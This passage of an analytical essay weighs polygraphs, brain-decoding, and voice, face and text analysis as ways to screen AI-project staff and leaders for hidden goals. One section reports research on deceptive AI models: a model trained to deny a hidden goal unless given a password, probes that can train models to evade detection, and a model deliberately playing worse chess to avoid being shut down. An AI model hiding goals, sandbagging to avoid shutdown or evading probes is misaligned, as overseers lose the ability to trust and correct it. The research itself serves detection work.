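Another team decoded inner speech, words that people only imagine saying, in four people with severe paralysis who already had electrodes in place. Imagined words produced weaker signals than words the participants tried to say, in much the same brain areas. With a large vocabulary, the system got at most about 74% of words right. The researchers could also pick up traces of numbers when participants silently counted shapes on a screen, without trying to communicate. To protect privacy, the team designed a version that decodes nothing until the user thinks of a password.

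AI projects won't require staff to have brain surgery, so methods that work from outside the skull matter more here, but they are much less accurate. In 2025, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones wrote in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that earlier attempts to transcribe speech from non-invasive recordings had not beaten chance on the standard measures. Their own system beat chance and scored 1.4 to 2.6 times as high as previous work on a measure of how well the decoded word sequences match the real ones, but the earlier scores were so low that its score could still be low.

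Typing has proved easier to decode. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* describes the first version of Brain2Qwerty, for which 35 volunteers memorised sentences of five to eight words and typed them without seeing the result. Some wore a cap of electrodes and others sat in a machine that records the brain's magnetic field. The software got 32% of characters wrong with the magnetic recordings and 67% with the cap. It relied partly on signals for moving the fingers, so it would have little to decode if someone stopped typing. A second version learned from 90 hours of typing by nine people and used a language model to tidy up the words.

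Researchers at the University of Texas use fMRI to decode the meaning of what somebody is hearing or imagining. Their system generates phrases, predicts the brain activity each would cause and keeps those whose predictions best match the scan. In 2023, more than nine words in ten differed from the original, but the text often had roughly the right meaning. Volunteers could defeat the system by silently counting or naming animals. The first version needed many hours of scans from each person, but a later one adapts to a new person in about an hour, according to Research & Development World.

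Conduit, the start-up behind the recent argument about telepathy, hopes to avoid most of that training. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports that in six months the company recorded about 10,000 hours of brain activity from thousands of people in a San Francisco basement, using helmets with several types of sensor. Conduit believes this is the largest collection of its kind. Its models are designed to decode the meaning of what someone is about to express from the few seconds of brain activity beforehand.

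If "thousands" means at least 2,000, Conduit recorded at most five hours per person on average, compared with ten for the second Brain2Qwerty. So the company seems to be betting that a model trained on enough people will work on strangers. That would matter for lie detection, since a suspect is unlikely to sit through hours of training. But the hours recorded don't measure accuracy, and the volunteers were trying to help.

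### Why decoding words is different from detecting lies

Even a perfect version of Conduit's helmet would not expose a lie, because it decodes the words a person means to say, and a liar means to say the lie. If an investigator asked the engineer who copied the weights whether she did it, she would mean to say, "I did not copy the weights," and the helmet would correctly display that sentence.

An engineer who lies about copying the weights may also be thinking the truth, and a device that picked up thoughts she wasn't trying to express might reveal it. The silent counting experiment suggests that this isn't absurd. But to use such a thought as evidence, an investigator would need to know whether it was a memory, a fear or a guess, and the words alone don't show that. An innocent engineer who hears the question may well think, "They've decided that I copied the weights," or imagine how she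 would have done it.

Even small errors matter, because dropping the word "not" from "I did not copy the weights" turns a denial into a confession. If a system gets 90.2% of words right and its mistakes are independent, it will get all six words of that sentence right only about 54% of the time. At 97.5% accuracy, the figure is 86%. Systems that use a language model to correct the text can also produce sentences that read smoothly but are wrong, because the model fills gaps with likely words.

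Someone could train a lie detector on brain recordings like Conduit's, collected from people who are lying and people who are telling the truth. A modern model trained on a huge dataset might find patterns that 33 people in a scanner could not reveal. But the trainer would have to know which statements were lies. The easiest way to know is to tell volunteers to lie, and the model would then learn to recognize instructed lies, along with any selfishness or effort that comes with them. More data would make the model better at separating these examples, even if the difference it detects is selfishness or effort rather than lying.

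### Eyes, voices and faces

Lie detection with cameras and microphones is cheaper than brain scanning and needs no cooperation beyond an interview. It doesn't have to be very accurate to outperform people, who usually detect lies with 54% accuracy when unaided. That figure also holds for lawyers, magistrates and psychiatrists, according to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (2013).

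EyeDetect, made by the American company Converus, measures eye movements and small changes in pupil size while someone answers questions. Unlike the eye-tracking tests of recognition, it is meant to detect lying. Uber has used it in Mexico to screen drivers, and the credit agency Experian has used it on staff in Colombia. The test assumes that lying takes mental effort, so it may mistake a difficult but honest answer for a lie, as brain scans can.

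Software that analyzes the voice for signs of stress has a poor record in practice. Between 2007 and 2010, British councils tried it on people who phoned about welfare benefits. Only five of the 23 councils in the trial judged it a success.

Silent Talker, which was developed in Manchester and became part of the iBorderCtrl border system, analyses more than 40 kinds of tiny movement in the face and head. Its developers claim it is 75% accurate. One of them, James O'Shea, said, "We don't know how it works." Avatar, a rival system, interviews travellers through a cartoon border guard while sensors record their voice, eyes and movements. The company selling it claims 83% to 85%. University of Maryland researchers reported 88% for software that judges videos of courtroom testimony.

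These figures are close to those for the polygraph, but most come from the people who built the systems. Silent Talker and Avatar were trained mainly on staged lies. Courtroom videos show real lies, but somebody has to decide who was lying, and a jury's verdict can be wrong.

If the training data for software like this includes several clips of one person, all of them lies, the program may also learn to recognise that person's face and label every later clip of them a lie. It will seem very accurate until it is tested on someone new. Developers can avoid this misleading result by testing only on people who were not in the training data, as Lee and colleagues did, but those people should also differ in age, language and culture. Much of the research has used white Europeans and Americans, while many staff at American AI projects grew up elsewhere.

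### Written words and language models

Analyzing text costs even less, and a project already has plenty of it in messages, reports and interview transcripts. In 2024, a team led from the University of Würzburg trained a language model on short statements about people's weekend plans, some true and some invented. The model classified 67% of new statements correctly.

That is clearly better than a person would do. To see what it would be worth to an AI project, assume that the classifier is equally accurate with lies and truthful statements, and that unaided judges are too. Then compare them with the strict polygraph test from the earlier examples, which was already generous, and with Kozel's 2009 brain scans:

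| Method | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Spy in the workforce (0.2%), after a fail | Leader with a plan (20%), after a fail | Leader with a plan (20%), after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 54% | 46% | 0.2% | 23% | 18% |
| Würzburg classifier | 67% | 33% | 0.4% | 34% | 11% |
| Kozel's scans | 100% | 67% | 0.3% | 27% | 0% |
| Strict polygraph | 80% | 16% | 1% | 56% | 6% |

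The zero for Kozel's scans comes from nine guilty volunteers, too few for a board to rely on. Apart from that result, the polygraph still does best. If a suspected leader failed the Würzburg classifier's test, the board's estimate that the leader was lying would rise from 20% to 34%. That assumes the classifier works as well on a chief executive's promises as on weekend plans, which is very doubtful.

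In 2023, the Italian psychologist Riccardo Loconte and his colleagues tested whether a language model trained to detect lies on some subjects could detect them on others. They used true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans for the future. When the training included all three, the model classified about four in five statements correctly. When they trained it on two and tested it on the third, it did little better than guessing. Apparently, the model had learned to recognize lies by their wording, and people word lies about their opinions differently from lies about their memories.

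General-purpose chatbots don't need this training, but their judgments were biased in experiments that David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published in 2025. The AI models judged whether people in recorded interviews were lying. In one set of interrogations, they correctly identified 86% of the lies but only 20% of the truthful answers. Because they called most people liars, a flag from them would multiply the odds of guilt by only 1.07 (0.858 / 0.805). When the setting was less like an interrogation, they believed most people instead.

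Models have improved a lot since then, and newer ones may detect signs of lying that these missed. But they can only detect signs that are in the text, and someone who has prepared a short, plausible statement, perhaps with a chatbot's help, may leave none in the wording.

A capable model could be far more useful if it had other evidence to compare with the statement. Given an engineer's account of her week, the access logs, her messages and her colleagues' accounts, it could look for contradictions. If she says she never opened a file and the log shows that she did, the project has caught a false statement without analyzing her face, voice or brain. She may have forgotten opening it, so somebody would need to ask her. The method also works only for things that leave a record, and private intentions usually don't.

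## Whether any test could reveal a hidden goal

Every method described so far makes mistakes, but supporters of lie detection can hope for a better one. Suppose an AI project had a perfect lie detector, which caught every statement the speaker believed to be false and never raised a false alarm. It would identify an engineer who had copied a model's weights, because she would know that she had done it. It would be less useful for judging what a chief executive would do with an AI system that nobody else could match.

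### Honest answers to vague questions

Even a perfect lie detector can only compare a statement with what the speaker means by it. It would therefore pass a chief executive who sincerely promised to respect democratic values but had an alarming idea of what those values are.

The comments on *The Need for Human Friendliness* contain a real disagreement of this type. Elithrion assumed that an AI could count as "provably friendly" if it correctly served one person's values. A commenter replied that an AI that gave its designer ultimate power over humanity would almost certainly not be friendly. Both could have passed a test that asked whether they wanted to build a friendly AI. Another commenter, who is autistic, worried that most people's idea of a good future would leave too little room for unusual minds. A leader could sincerely promise a good future for everyone and still have such an idea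 in mind.

An examiner could instead ask about facts, such as "Does any model obey you in a way that the board doesn't know about?" If the detector never errs, each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions could pick out one plan from about a million (2²⁰). This works only if the real plan is among the possibilities the examiner has thought of.

A careful schemer might also mislead the examiner without saying anything false. Lie detectors for AI models have the same problem. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) offers a possible solution, which is to finish by asking the model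 whether it answered everything as a fully informed user would expect.

A board could similarly ask its chief executive whether they are hiding anything it would want to know. A schemer would have to admit it or tell a lie that the detector would catch. Many honest people would also have to say yes, since they may be keeping quiet about a job offer or an illness, but the examiner could then ask what they were hiding. A good examiner can therefore mostly get around the vagueness of the question when a leader is deliberately hiding something. Vagueness is a bigger problem when the leader has an alarming idea of good government and has never thought of it as a secret.

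### Leaders who deceive themselves

A perfect lie detector would also pass a chief executive who sincerely but wrongly believed she would give up emergency powers when the emergency ended.

The earlier example of 1,000 leaders, 200 of whom have a hidden plan, assumed that all 200 know about it. Suppose instead that 200 would misuse their power but only half of them realise it. (The half is invented.) The other 100 are as sincere as the 800 leaders who would behave well, so they get the same results on any test:

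| | Strict polygraph | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a leader who fails would misuse power | 43% | 100% |
| Chance that a leader who passes would misuse power | 13% | 11% |

A perfect lie detector would never accuse an honest leader, which is a huge improvement. But passing the test would be only slightly more reassuring, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from people who have fooled themselves.

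One argument for lie detection is that a leader who doesn't know that she will misuse power can't secretly prepare to do so. She won't have made a model loyal to herself or exempted her account from the rules, so the project's logs and reviewers should still be working when she is tempted. The examiner can also ask about her past, for example whether she has ever kept a temporary power longer than she promised. She will probably remember doing so, even if she has an excuse.

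### Plans made after the test

Even a perfect detector would have passed the government official in Forethought's scenario, who forms his plan only after taking charge.

Real spies' motives can change with events too. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, began spying for Cuba in the mid-1980s out of anger at American policy towards Nicaragua. After Nicaraguans elected a new president in 1990, her original reason no longer applied, by her own account. She went on spying because she had come to fear that the United States would invade Cuba, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). If she had truthfully explained her motives in 1985, her answer would have been out of date a few years later.

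The natural reply is to test people repeatedly. Suppose a leader forms a plan at a random moment and needs *d* weeks to carry it out, and tests take place every *T* weeks. If *d* is less than *T*, the chance that a test takes place during those *d* weeks is *d*/*T*. With yearly tests, the chance is 50% for a plan that takes 26 weeks. If obedient AI systems did most of the work and the plan took only two weeks, the chance would be 4%, and monthly testing would raise it only to about 46%.

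A leader couldn't evade repeated testing by waiting until the day after a test to act, because they would have to hide that plan during the test. Such testing is weakest against people who change their minds suddenly when an opportunity appears.

### A part played for decades

Elithrion worries that someone who had simulated a set of goals for decades might not register as lying. This is plausible for real instruments, because long practice could reduce both the fear and the effort of lying. But to beat the perfect detector, the person would have to believe in the false goals while answering, then recover the real ones when it was time to act on them.

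A commenter on the post thought it at least as likely that the goals a person pretended to have would become most of their real goals. Somebody who had pretended to care about humanity for 30 years would mostly care about humanity, so passing the test would be the correct result. The commenter added that a group of conspirators might keep to the original plan better than one person, but their secret would also be more likely to come out.

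Another reply described how a clever plotter might stay committed to a hidden goal. After every success or hardship, the plotter would think, "All this is for my ultimate goal!" When the time came to act, giving up the goal would feel like betraying years of effort. The writer conceded that there is probably a trade-off between pretending easily and staying faithful to the original goal.

Someone with a hidden goal faces a trade-off. If he keeps thinking about the goal, he knows he has it, and a perfect detector would catch him denying it. If he stops thinking about it, he may pass, but he may also lose the goal. To avoid both outcomes, he needs a goal that stays out of his mind whenever anyone might ask about it and later returns intact. Perhaps some people could manage this, but it is much harder than lying without showing it.

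Victor Manuel Rocha's case shows that someone can play a part for decades without it becoming real. Rocha started working secretly for Cuba in 1973, joined the US State Department in 1981 and served as ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002. SPYSCAPE's *Ex-US Ambassador Victor Manuel Rocha Admits Being a Cuban Spy* reports that he adopted the "legend", or cover, of a right-wing person. In 2022 and 2023, he met an undercover FBI agent who posed as his new Cuban contact, and he described his work as "more than a grand slam". According to the Justice Department, Rocha consistently called the United States "the enemy" and used "we" to mean himself and Cuba.

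Rocha is only one man, and people are probably more likely to hear about cases like his than about agents who came to believe in their cover. Such an agent would probably stop spying, and the FBI might never find him. Unlike a person with a private ambition to rule, Rocha also travelled abroad to meet Cuban intelligence officers, who could remind him which side he was on. In any case, Rocha always knew whom he worked for, so a perfect lie detector would have exposed him with one question.

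### Spies who passed

Polygraphs have failed to catch spies who knew what they were hiding. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, in April 1985. He passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991, according to the U.S. Congress's 1994 report on the case.

In 1986, Ames reacted to a question about whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. The examiner accepted his explanation and passed him. The FBI reviewed the charts in 1993 and found signs of deception on that question and on others about leaking secrets. The polygraph may therefore have recorded deception that the examiner missed, although Ames was a suspect by 1993, which could have influenced how the FBI read the charts.

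In 1991, Aldrich Ames reacted to a polygraph question about hiding contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped the test, and four days later a different examiner passed him. CIA investigators already had doubts about him because of his money, but the pass made them less suspicious. After a report from Colombia seemed to confirm that his wife's family was rich, they put the inquiry on hold. Ames remained at the CIA until his arrest in February 1994.

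Meanwhile, the CIA had spent a year investigating one of his colleagues, who had a history of difficult polygraph examinations and seemed to have too much money. The money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took up much of the time of the only investigator assigned to find out who had betrayed the CIA's Soviet agents.

Several polygraph examiners later blamed the people who had tested Ames for being too friendly to make him fear detection. Ames said that the KGB had never trained him to beat the test, and that he saw it as "rolling the dice", because he might have had problems even if he had been telling the truth. But he also said that he might not have started spying if he had known that he would face a polygraph the following year. His statement is some evidence that polygraphs deter spying, but he had a long record of lying.

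Aldrich Ames's spending was a better clue to his spying than his polygraph results. Between April 1985 and November 1993, he spent at least $1.4 million, while his take-home pay was about $336,000. A colleague reported his unexplained wealth in 1989.

Montes also got past the polygraph. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General covers the episode under the heading "Montes Encounters and Beats the Polygraph", though most of the details are redacted. One supervisor knew she leaned left politically but never questioned her loyalty. She spied for 16 years and received one of the highest awards in American intelligence during that time.

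Cases like those of Ames and Montes can't show how often polygraphs miss spies, because nobody knows how many other spies passed or how many people the test deterred. A perfect lie detector would have caught both of them, because they had contacts, payments or secret meetings to lie about. Someone with only a private ambition would have nothing like that to lie about.

### Decoding intentions from brain activity

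A project might hope to avoid questions and look for the goal in the brain. *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (Haynes, Sakai and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Eight people in an fMRI scanner secretly chose between adding and subtracting, and held that choice in mind for between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds. Two numbers then appeared, followed by four possible answers, and the answer each person picked revealed which operation they had chosen. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could know during the wait which button to press, and the scans couldn't simply have picked up preparation for a particular finger movement.

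A classifier trained on some of the scans could tell from others whether a person was about to add or subtract. It was most accurate in a region near the front of the brain, at 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. That region was equally active for both choices, and only the detailed pattern of activity differed.

The Max Planck Society's *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007) introduced the result by mentioning everyday plans, such as returning a book to a friend. The volunteers hadn't planned anything so complicated, and later studies have stayed closer to arithmetic than to politics:

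- *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* tried to predict simple decisions before people were aware of making them. The earliest sign came about seven and a half seconds beforehand, and accuracy never exceeded 57%.
- In *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, people imagined themselves in a particular situation and chose what to do there. This is closer to a real plan, but the researchers acknowledge that the situations were imaginary and that the volunteers only pressed a button.
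- *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals* distinguished between intentions to imagine different types of movement.

Haynes and colleagues knew that each volunteer intended one of two things, whereas somebody scanning a chief executive would have to tell an intention to seize control from everything else she might intend. Their classifier also needed examples of each choice, which the volunteers' answers labelled a few seconds later. A project can't collect repeated examples of its chief executive choosing whether to seize power.

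The volunteers were also concentrating on their choice. Once they began the sum, the classifier could no longer detect their choice in the region where it had worked best, so it had probably detected the intention only while people were holding it in mind. An ambition persists even when a person is asleep or thinking about other things, so the brain must store it in some lasting form, while fMRI tracks activity from moment to moment. An examiner could bring the ambition to mind by asking about it, but the question would also make an innocent person think about seizing power.

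Suppose a scan could somehow recognise such a plan as accurately as the classifier distinguished adding from subtracting, with a sensitivity of 71% and a false positive rate of 29%. If a board thought there was a 20% chance that its leader had a hidden plan, a flag would raise the estimate to 38%, compared with 56% for the strict polygraph in the earlier example.

### Lie detectors for AI models

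Brain scanners may be too crude. Researchers can use AI models to find out what better measurements might achieve, because they can measure everything that happens inside a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number exactly and rerun the same conversation with one word changed.

Researchers can then train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects signs of lying in these numbers. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in test scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a test for humans were that accurate, a project with 1,000 staff would wrongly flag about ten people instead of 160. Cundy and Gleave also found that training a model with such a probe can make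 the model either more honest or better at evading detection.

FAR.AI has a good argument for expecting probes to work. A model could learn to answer "no" to "Are you misaligned?" as a reflex. But to lie only when it won't get caught, or to invent plausible excuses, it probably has to keep track of both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving someone, which should leave traces in its internal activations. To show why probes matter, FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question and to deny having this goal. The model denied it convincingly unless the questioner gave a password, so an investigator who saw only the denials might find no evidence of the goal.

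Checking that a probe really detects deception is difficult. Researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't have enough of these. Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on *strategic* deception, in which a model tries to make somebody believe something false to achieve an aim.

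Some apparent lies may be like the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. An experimenter could investigate by seeing what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anybody called Alice may likewise have learned a reflex, with no aim of misleading her.

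Other apparent lies may be play-acting. In one widely used test, a model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told him it was, but also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write prompts like those in the test, it very often guessed an AI researcher. The answer to the president was a lie by the test's rules, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

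A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. By contrast, models playing characters from the White House test or a similar one almost always went back to calling themselves Gemini when told to stop role-playing. So it may sometimes be wrong to call a model a liar for claiming to be Qwen. This resembles Elithrion's worry about the lifelong actor, though the actor needs decades of practice and the model needs only a paragraph of text.

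Some models write out their reasoning, and a written plan to deceive the user is a fairly clear example of deception. But Smith and colleagues warn that a detector tested only on such examples might recognise written plans and miss unwritten ones. Polygraph studies that rely on confessions have a similar weakness, because they leave out liars who did not confess.

Hopkins and colleagues tried to collect better examples. They asked models questions neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted the earlier ones. In one setting, they told a model that it would be permanently shut down if its chess rating got too high. The model then chose the worse of two moves and stood by it when challenged. The researchers gathered about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. A second check, in which another AI model reviewed the evidence, changed about a quarter of the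 labels, and the researchers still found the result hard to trust.

Researchers then trained models to judge whether their own statements were lies. On types of lie included in the training, the accuracy index rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model whether it had lied. Detectors trained on other lies rarely recognised deliberate underperformance. One trained on false denials of a different ability did well on the chess lies, apparently because both involved claiming to be unable to do something. Loconte's language model had shown the same weakness with human statements.

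One reason may be that some of the "lies" were closer to self-deception. In another setting, the researchers showed the model examples in which the starred answer was always correct, then put a star next to a wrong answer. The model picked the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that it may have had no access to the real cause of its choice and made up a plausible reason. If so, there was no hidden knowledge for a detector to find.

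More encouragingly, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an index of 0.98 to 0.99 on these lies without special training. Models also did better when the researchers asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when they asked "Did you lie?" But a model that judges a transcript relies mostly on evidence in the text rather than on access to the AI's hidden thoughts, so it may have little to go on if the transcript contains only a well-prepared denial. The failure on new lies came from training models on their outputs, so it doesn't rule out a probe that works better, though FAR.AI agrees that researchers have done too little to find out whether probes work on unfamiliar lies.

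### How far the comparison carries to people

The results for AI models suggest that the same problems could occur with human brains, but they don't prove it. In some ways people are easier to understand. A line of text won't change who a chief executive thinks she is. Smith and colleagues point out that observers can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then work out what it believes from what it does. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. Many models also only produce text, whereas observers may see a person who denies wanting power quietly gathering it.

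In other ways, people are much harder to study than models. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times from exactly the same starting point, but a chief executive would remember having been asked before. Researchers can also give a probe access to every number in a model, and no scanner records a brain that completely.

A complete record of the brain might not be enough either, because a goal may not be located in any single place. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, even though the program may contain nothing that represents them. Each one could emerge separately from the program's search for good moves. A leader's wish for control might similarly be a pattern in many decisions, each made for what seemed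 to her a sensible reason. A colleague of ten years might notice this pattern before any scanner could detect it. A leader who was consciously plotting would be different, since she would have to remember her plan to carry it out.

To build a detector for that kind of plan, researchers would need recordings from people hiding a goal they had held for years, and from people who weren't. Most known examples are spies like Rocha who have already confessed. A researcher could ask him to lie about Cuba in a scanner, but he would be lying on instruction to someone who knew the truth.

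## How testing changes a project, and who would control the detector

Introducing lie detector tests changes how employees behave, even if the tests never catch anyone. Honest specialists may leave, and liars may adjust what they say. The closest precedent for an AI project is the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories, which hold secrets that foreign states want and depend on scientists who are hard to replace.

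### The weapons laboratories

In 1998, intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts over his handling of classified information, but never with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count.

The department had previously used polygraphs only to investigate specific events, but in March 1999 it began screening staff with them. Cumming gives figures for how many people officials or Congress wanted to test:

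| When | Whose decision or plan | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department's first programme | About 800 |
| August 1999 | The department's proposed expansion | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, after staff protested | 800 |
| April 2003 | Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham | More than 20,000 |
| September 2003 | Abraham's deputy, Kyle McSlarrow | About 4,500 |
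| 2006–07 | The department's final rule | 2,000 to 2,500 |

Richardson couldn't limit the tests to his smaller number of staff, because Congress had written the tests into law. The next year, Congress extended them to more staff with access to intelligence material.

In 2000, an expert panel working for the House intelligence committee called the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence. But it also found that many laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude to the test, some for careful reasons and some for emotional ones. The panel thought scientists were a particular problem because they are most comfortable with techniques that are precise and reliable, which the polygraph is not. AI researchers would probably react similarly.

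Congress changed direction in 2001 and told the Department of Energy to design a new programme that took account of the National Research Council's forthcoming review. The review concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham nevertheless proposed to keep the existing system, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Most public comments on the proposal were critical, and some managers at the laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. Pete Domenici, the Republican chairman of the Senate energy committee, said he was "appalled" that the department was still testing so many people.

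The Department of Energy proposed a narrower programme in 2005. According to its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), ten individuals and groups sent written comments, and only one supported making the polygraph an integral part of the programme.

The final rule ended general screening without a specific cause but still allowed polygraph tests of people whom nobody suspected. It gave five grounds for a test: signs of undisclosed foreign ties, a specific incident, random selection, and two that applied when another agency required a test before it would work with the employee. The department kept random tests partly because the National Research Council had suggested that they might deter people better than predictable ones. It also argued that it couldn't abandon polygraphs altogether because Congress had ordered it to have a polygraph programme.

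The version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026 still has essentially the same grounds for testing. The people the department may select at random include system administrators who can override the safeguards on classified computers. Their equivalents at an AI project would be the few engineers who can alter its logs.

### What screening costs a project

Critics of the Energy Department's polygraph programme argued that it had kept good scientists away from the laboratories and caused others to quit, according to Fox News' *Energy Department ends polygraph tests for high security workers*, which gives no count of the people lost. The National Research Council also took the risk seriously, noting that rejecting a nuclear physicist probably does more harm than rejecting a baggage screener, because the physicist will be hard to replace and will struggle to find another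 job.

AI researchers are also hard to replace, and they can easily find other jobs. A researcher who resents the tests can join a competitor, which may have weaker safeguards. In the earlier example of a 1,000-person project, if testing drove away just 1% of the staff, the project would lose ten people to catch an average of 1.6 spies. That might still be worthwhile if the spies were dangerous enough. But the ten might include some of the most independent-minded staff, who would be the most likely to object if their chief executive did something alarming.

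Those who stay may work less well. The National Research Council thought that regular tests that could put innocent employees under suspicion of disloyalty might make them anxious and less productive. In 2002, a commission on security at the laboratories, led by the former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, reported "severe morale problems" from the polygraph programme and warned that using the polygraph as a simplistic screening device would "eventually undermine the very goal of good security". This could happen, for example, if staff who feel distrusted stop reporting their own mistakes or a colleague's odd behaviour.

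The Council also worried that passing a polygraph would make an agency relax its other checks. Suppose that a project's ordinary checks catch 40% of spies, and that it adds a polygraph test with a lenient threshold that catches 20%. (These figures are invented.) If the two make independent errors, together they catch

1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%

Now suppose that the security office becomes less careful with people who have passed, so that its ordinary checks catch only 20% of the remaining spies. The total falls to

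1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

The project would then have been better off without the polygraph. In this example, the test does more harm than good if it causes the ordinary checks to fall below 25%.

The Hamre Commission still wanted polygraph tests for people with access to the most sensitive secrets, but it put more emphasis on changes in management and technology that would make spying harder and easier to notice. The Council approved because such changes reduce the damage an undetected spy can do. Logs and independent reviewers would do the same at an AI project.

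### Why a better detector can lead to more lies

A liar who knows about a detector might respond by lying more. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model of one person trying to persuade another. In its example, politicians always want a war, but voters want one only if it would be good for them. A similar conflict could arise between a chief executive and her board.

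Suppose the chief executive regularly brings proposals to the board. One-third are harmless, and the others would give her more private control over the company's AI. She knows which are harmless and wants the board to approve them all. The board approves a proposal only if it is at least 50% likely to be harmless. She labels each one "harmless" or "harmful". The board knows how often she lies but can't tell which of her labels are lies.

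Without a detector, she truthfully calls every harmless proposal harmless, and says the same about a share *x* of the harmful ones. When she calls a proposal harmless, the chance that she is telling the truth is

(1/3) / (1/3 + (2/3) × *x*)

This is at least 50% if *x* is at most one-half. So she lies about half of the harmful proposals, and the board is just barely willing to believe her.

Now the board acquires a detector that catches each lie with probability *q* and never flags a true statement. If she went on lying at the same rate, an unflagged "harmless" would be more believable than before. She can use up this extra credibility by lying more often, until

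*x* × (1 − *q*) = 1/2

If the detector catches 20% of lies, she lies about 62.5% of the harmful proposals. If it catches half, she lies about all of them. These are the results for 300 proposals, 200 of which are harmful:

| Share of lies caught | Lies about harmful proposals | Of those, caught | Harmful proposals approved | Correct decisions by the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
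| 20% | 125 | 25 | 100 | 200 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 75% | 187 | 140 | 60 | 240 |

If the detector improved from useless to catching half of all lies, the board would still approve 100 harmful proposals, and it would make no more correct decisions than if it had ignored her and rejected everything. The security office might well conclude that the detector was a great success, because it would see the number of lies caught rise from zero to 100.

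Once the detector catches more than half of her lies, the board starts to benefit, because she is already lying about every harmful proposal and can't compensate by lying about more. Her best strategy is then to also call some harmless proposals harmful, so that a proposal she calls harmful has a good enough chance of being harmless for the board to approve it.

The point at which a detector starts to help depends on the share of proposals that are harmless (*μ*) and how sure the board needs to be (*t*):

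threshold = 1 − *μ*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *μ*))

With *μ* at one-third and *t* at one-half, the threshold is 50%. If the board insisted on being 90% sure, the threshold would rise to about 94%. A board that cautious needs a detector less, because without one the chief executive could get away with lying about only 6% of the harmful proposals. Ederer and Min conclude that a better detector is worth paying for only if it takes accuracy past the threshold.

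The model leaves out some important features of a real company. In particular, when the detector catches the chief executive lying, she loses only the proposal in question. A real board would probably dismiss her after a few lies, and she might lie much less if she expected this.

The model also assumes that she commits to a rate of lying and keeps to it, even when she would prefer to lie more. Ederer and Min relax this assumption by letting her commitment bind only some of the time. In the example with a detector that catches 20% of lies, the result holds if the commitment binds at least 37.5% of the time. If it binds less often, a better detector helps both sides. Other economists have studied liars who can't commit at all and found that lie detection reduces lying.

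Real detectors also flag honest people. In the model, a weak detector with a very low rate of false alarms still leaves the board no better off, and the chief executive loses some harmless proposals too. The model also takes the detection rate as given, though a person who learned countermeasures could lower it.

In one extension, there are at least three possible situations instead of two, and the chief executive can choose statements that the board already knows to be literally false. Flagging them tells the board nothing new, so no detector makes any difference, however accurate it is. This seems unlikely to happen in a boardroom, because the board would have to understand an elaborate code. But if the board can respond in more than two ways, such as approving part of a proposal, even a weak detector can sometimes reduce the chief executive's influence.

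A more practical problem is that she might refuse to answer. Suppose she says nothing about the 100 harmless proposals and 100 of the harmful ones, and admits that the other 100 are harmful. Each proposal she is silent about then has a 50% chance of being harmless, so the board approves it. Because she never lies, even a perfect detector has nothing to flag. The board could prevent this by deciding in advance to reject any proposal she won't answer questions about, but it would have to stick to that rule even when she said that answering would reveal a trade secret.

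### What the law allows

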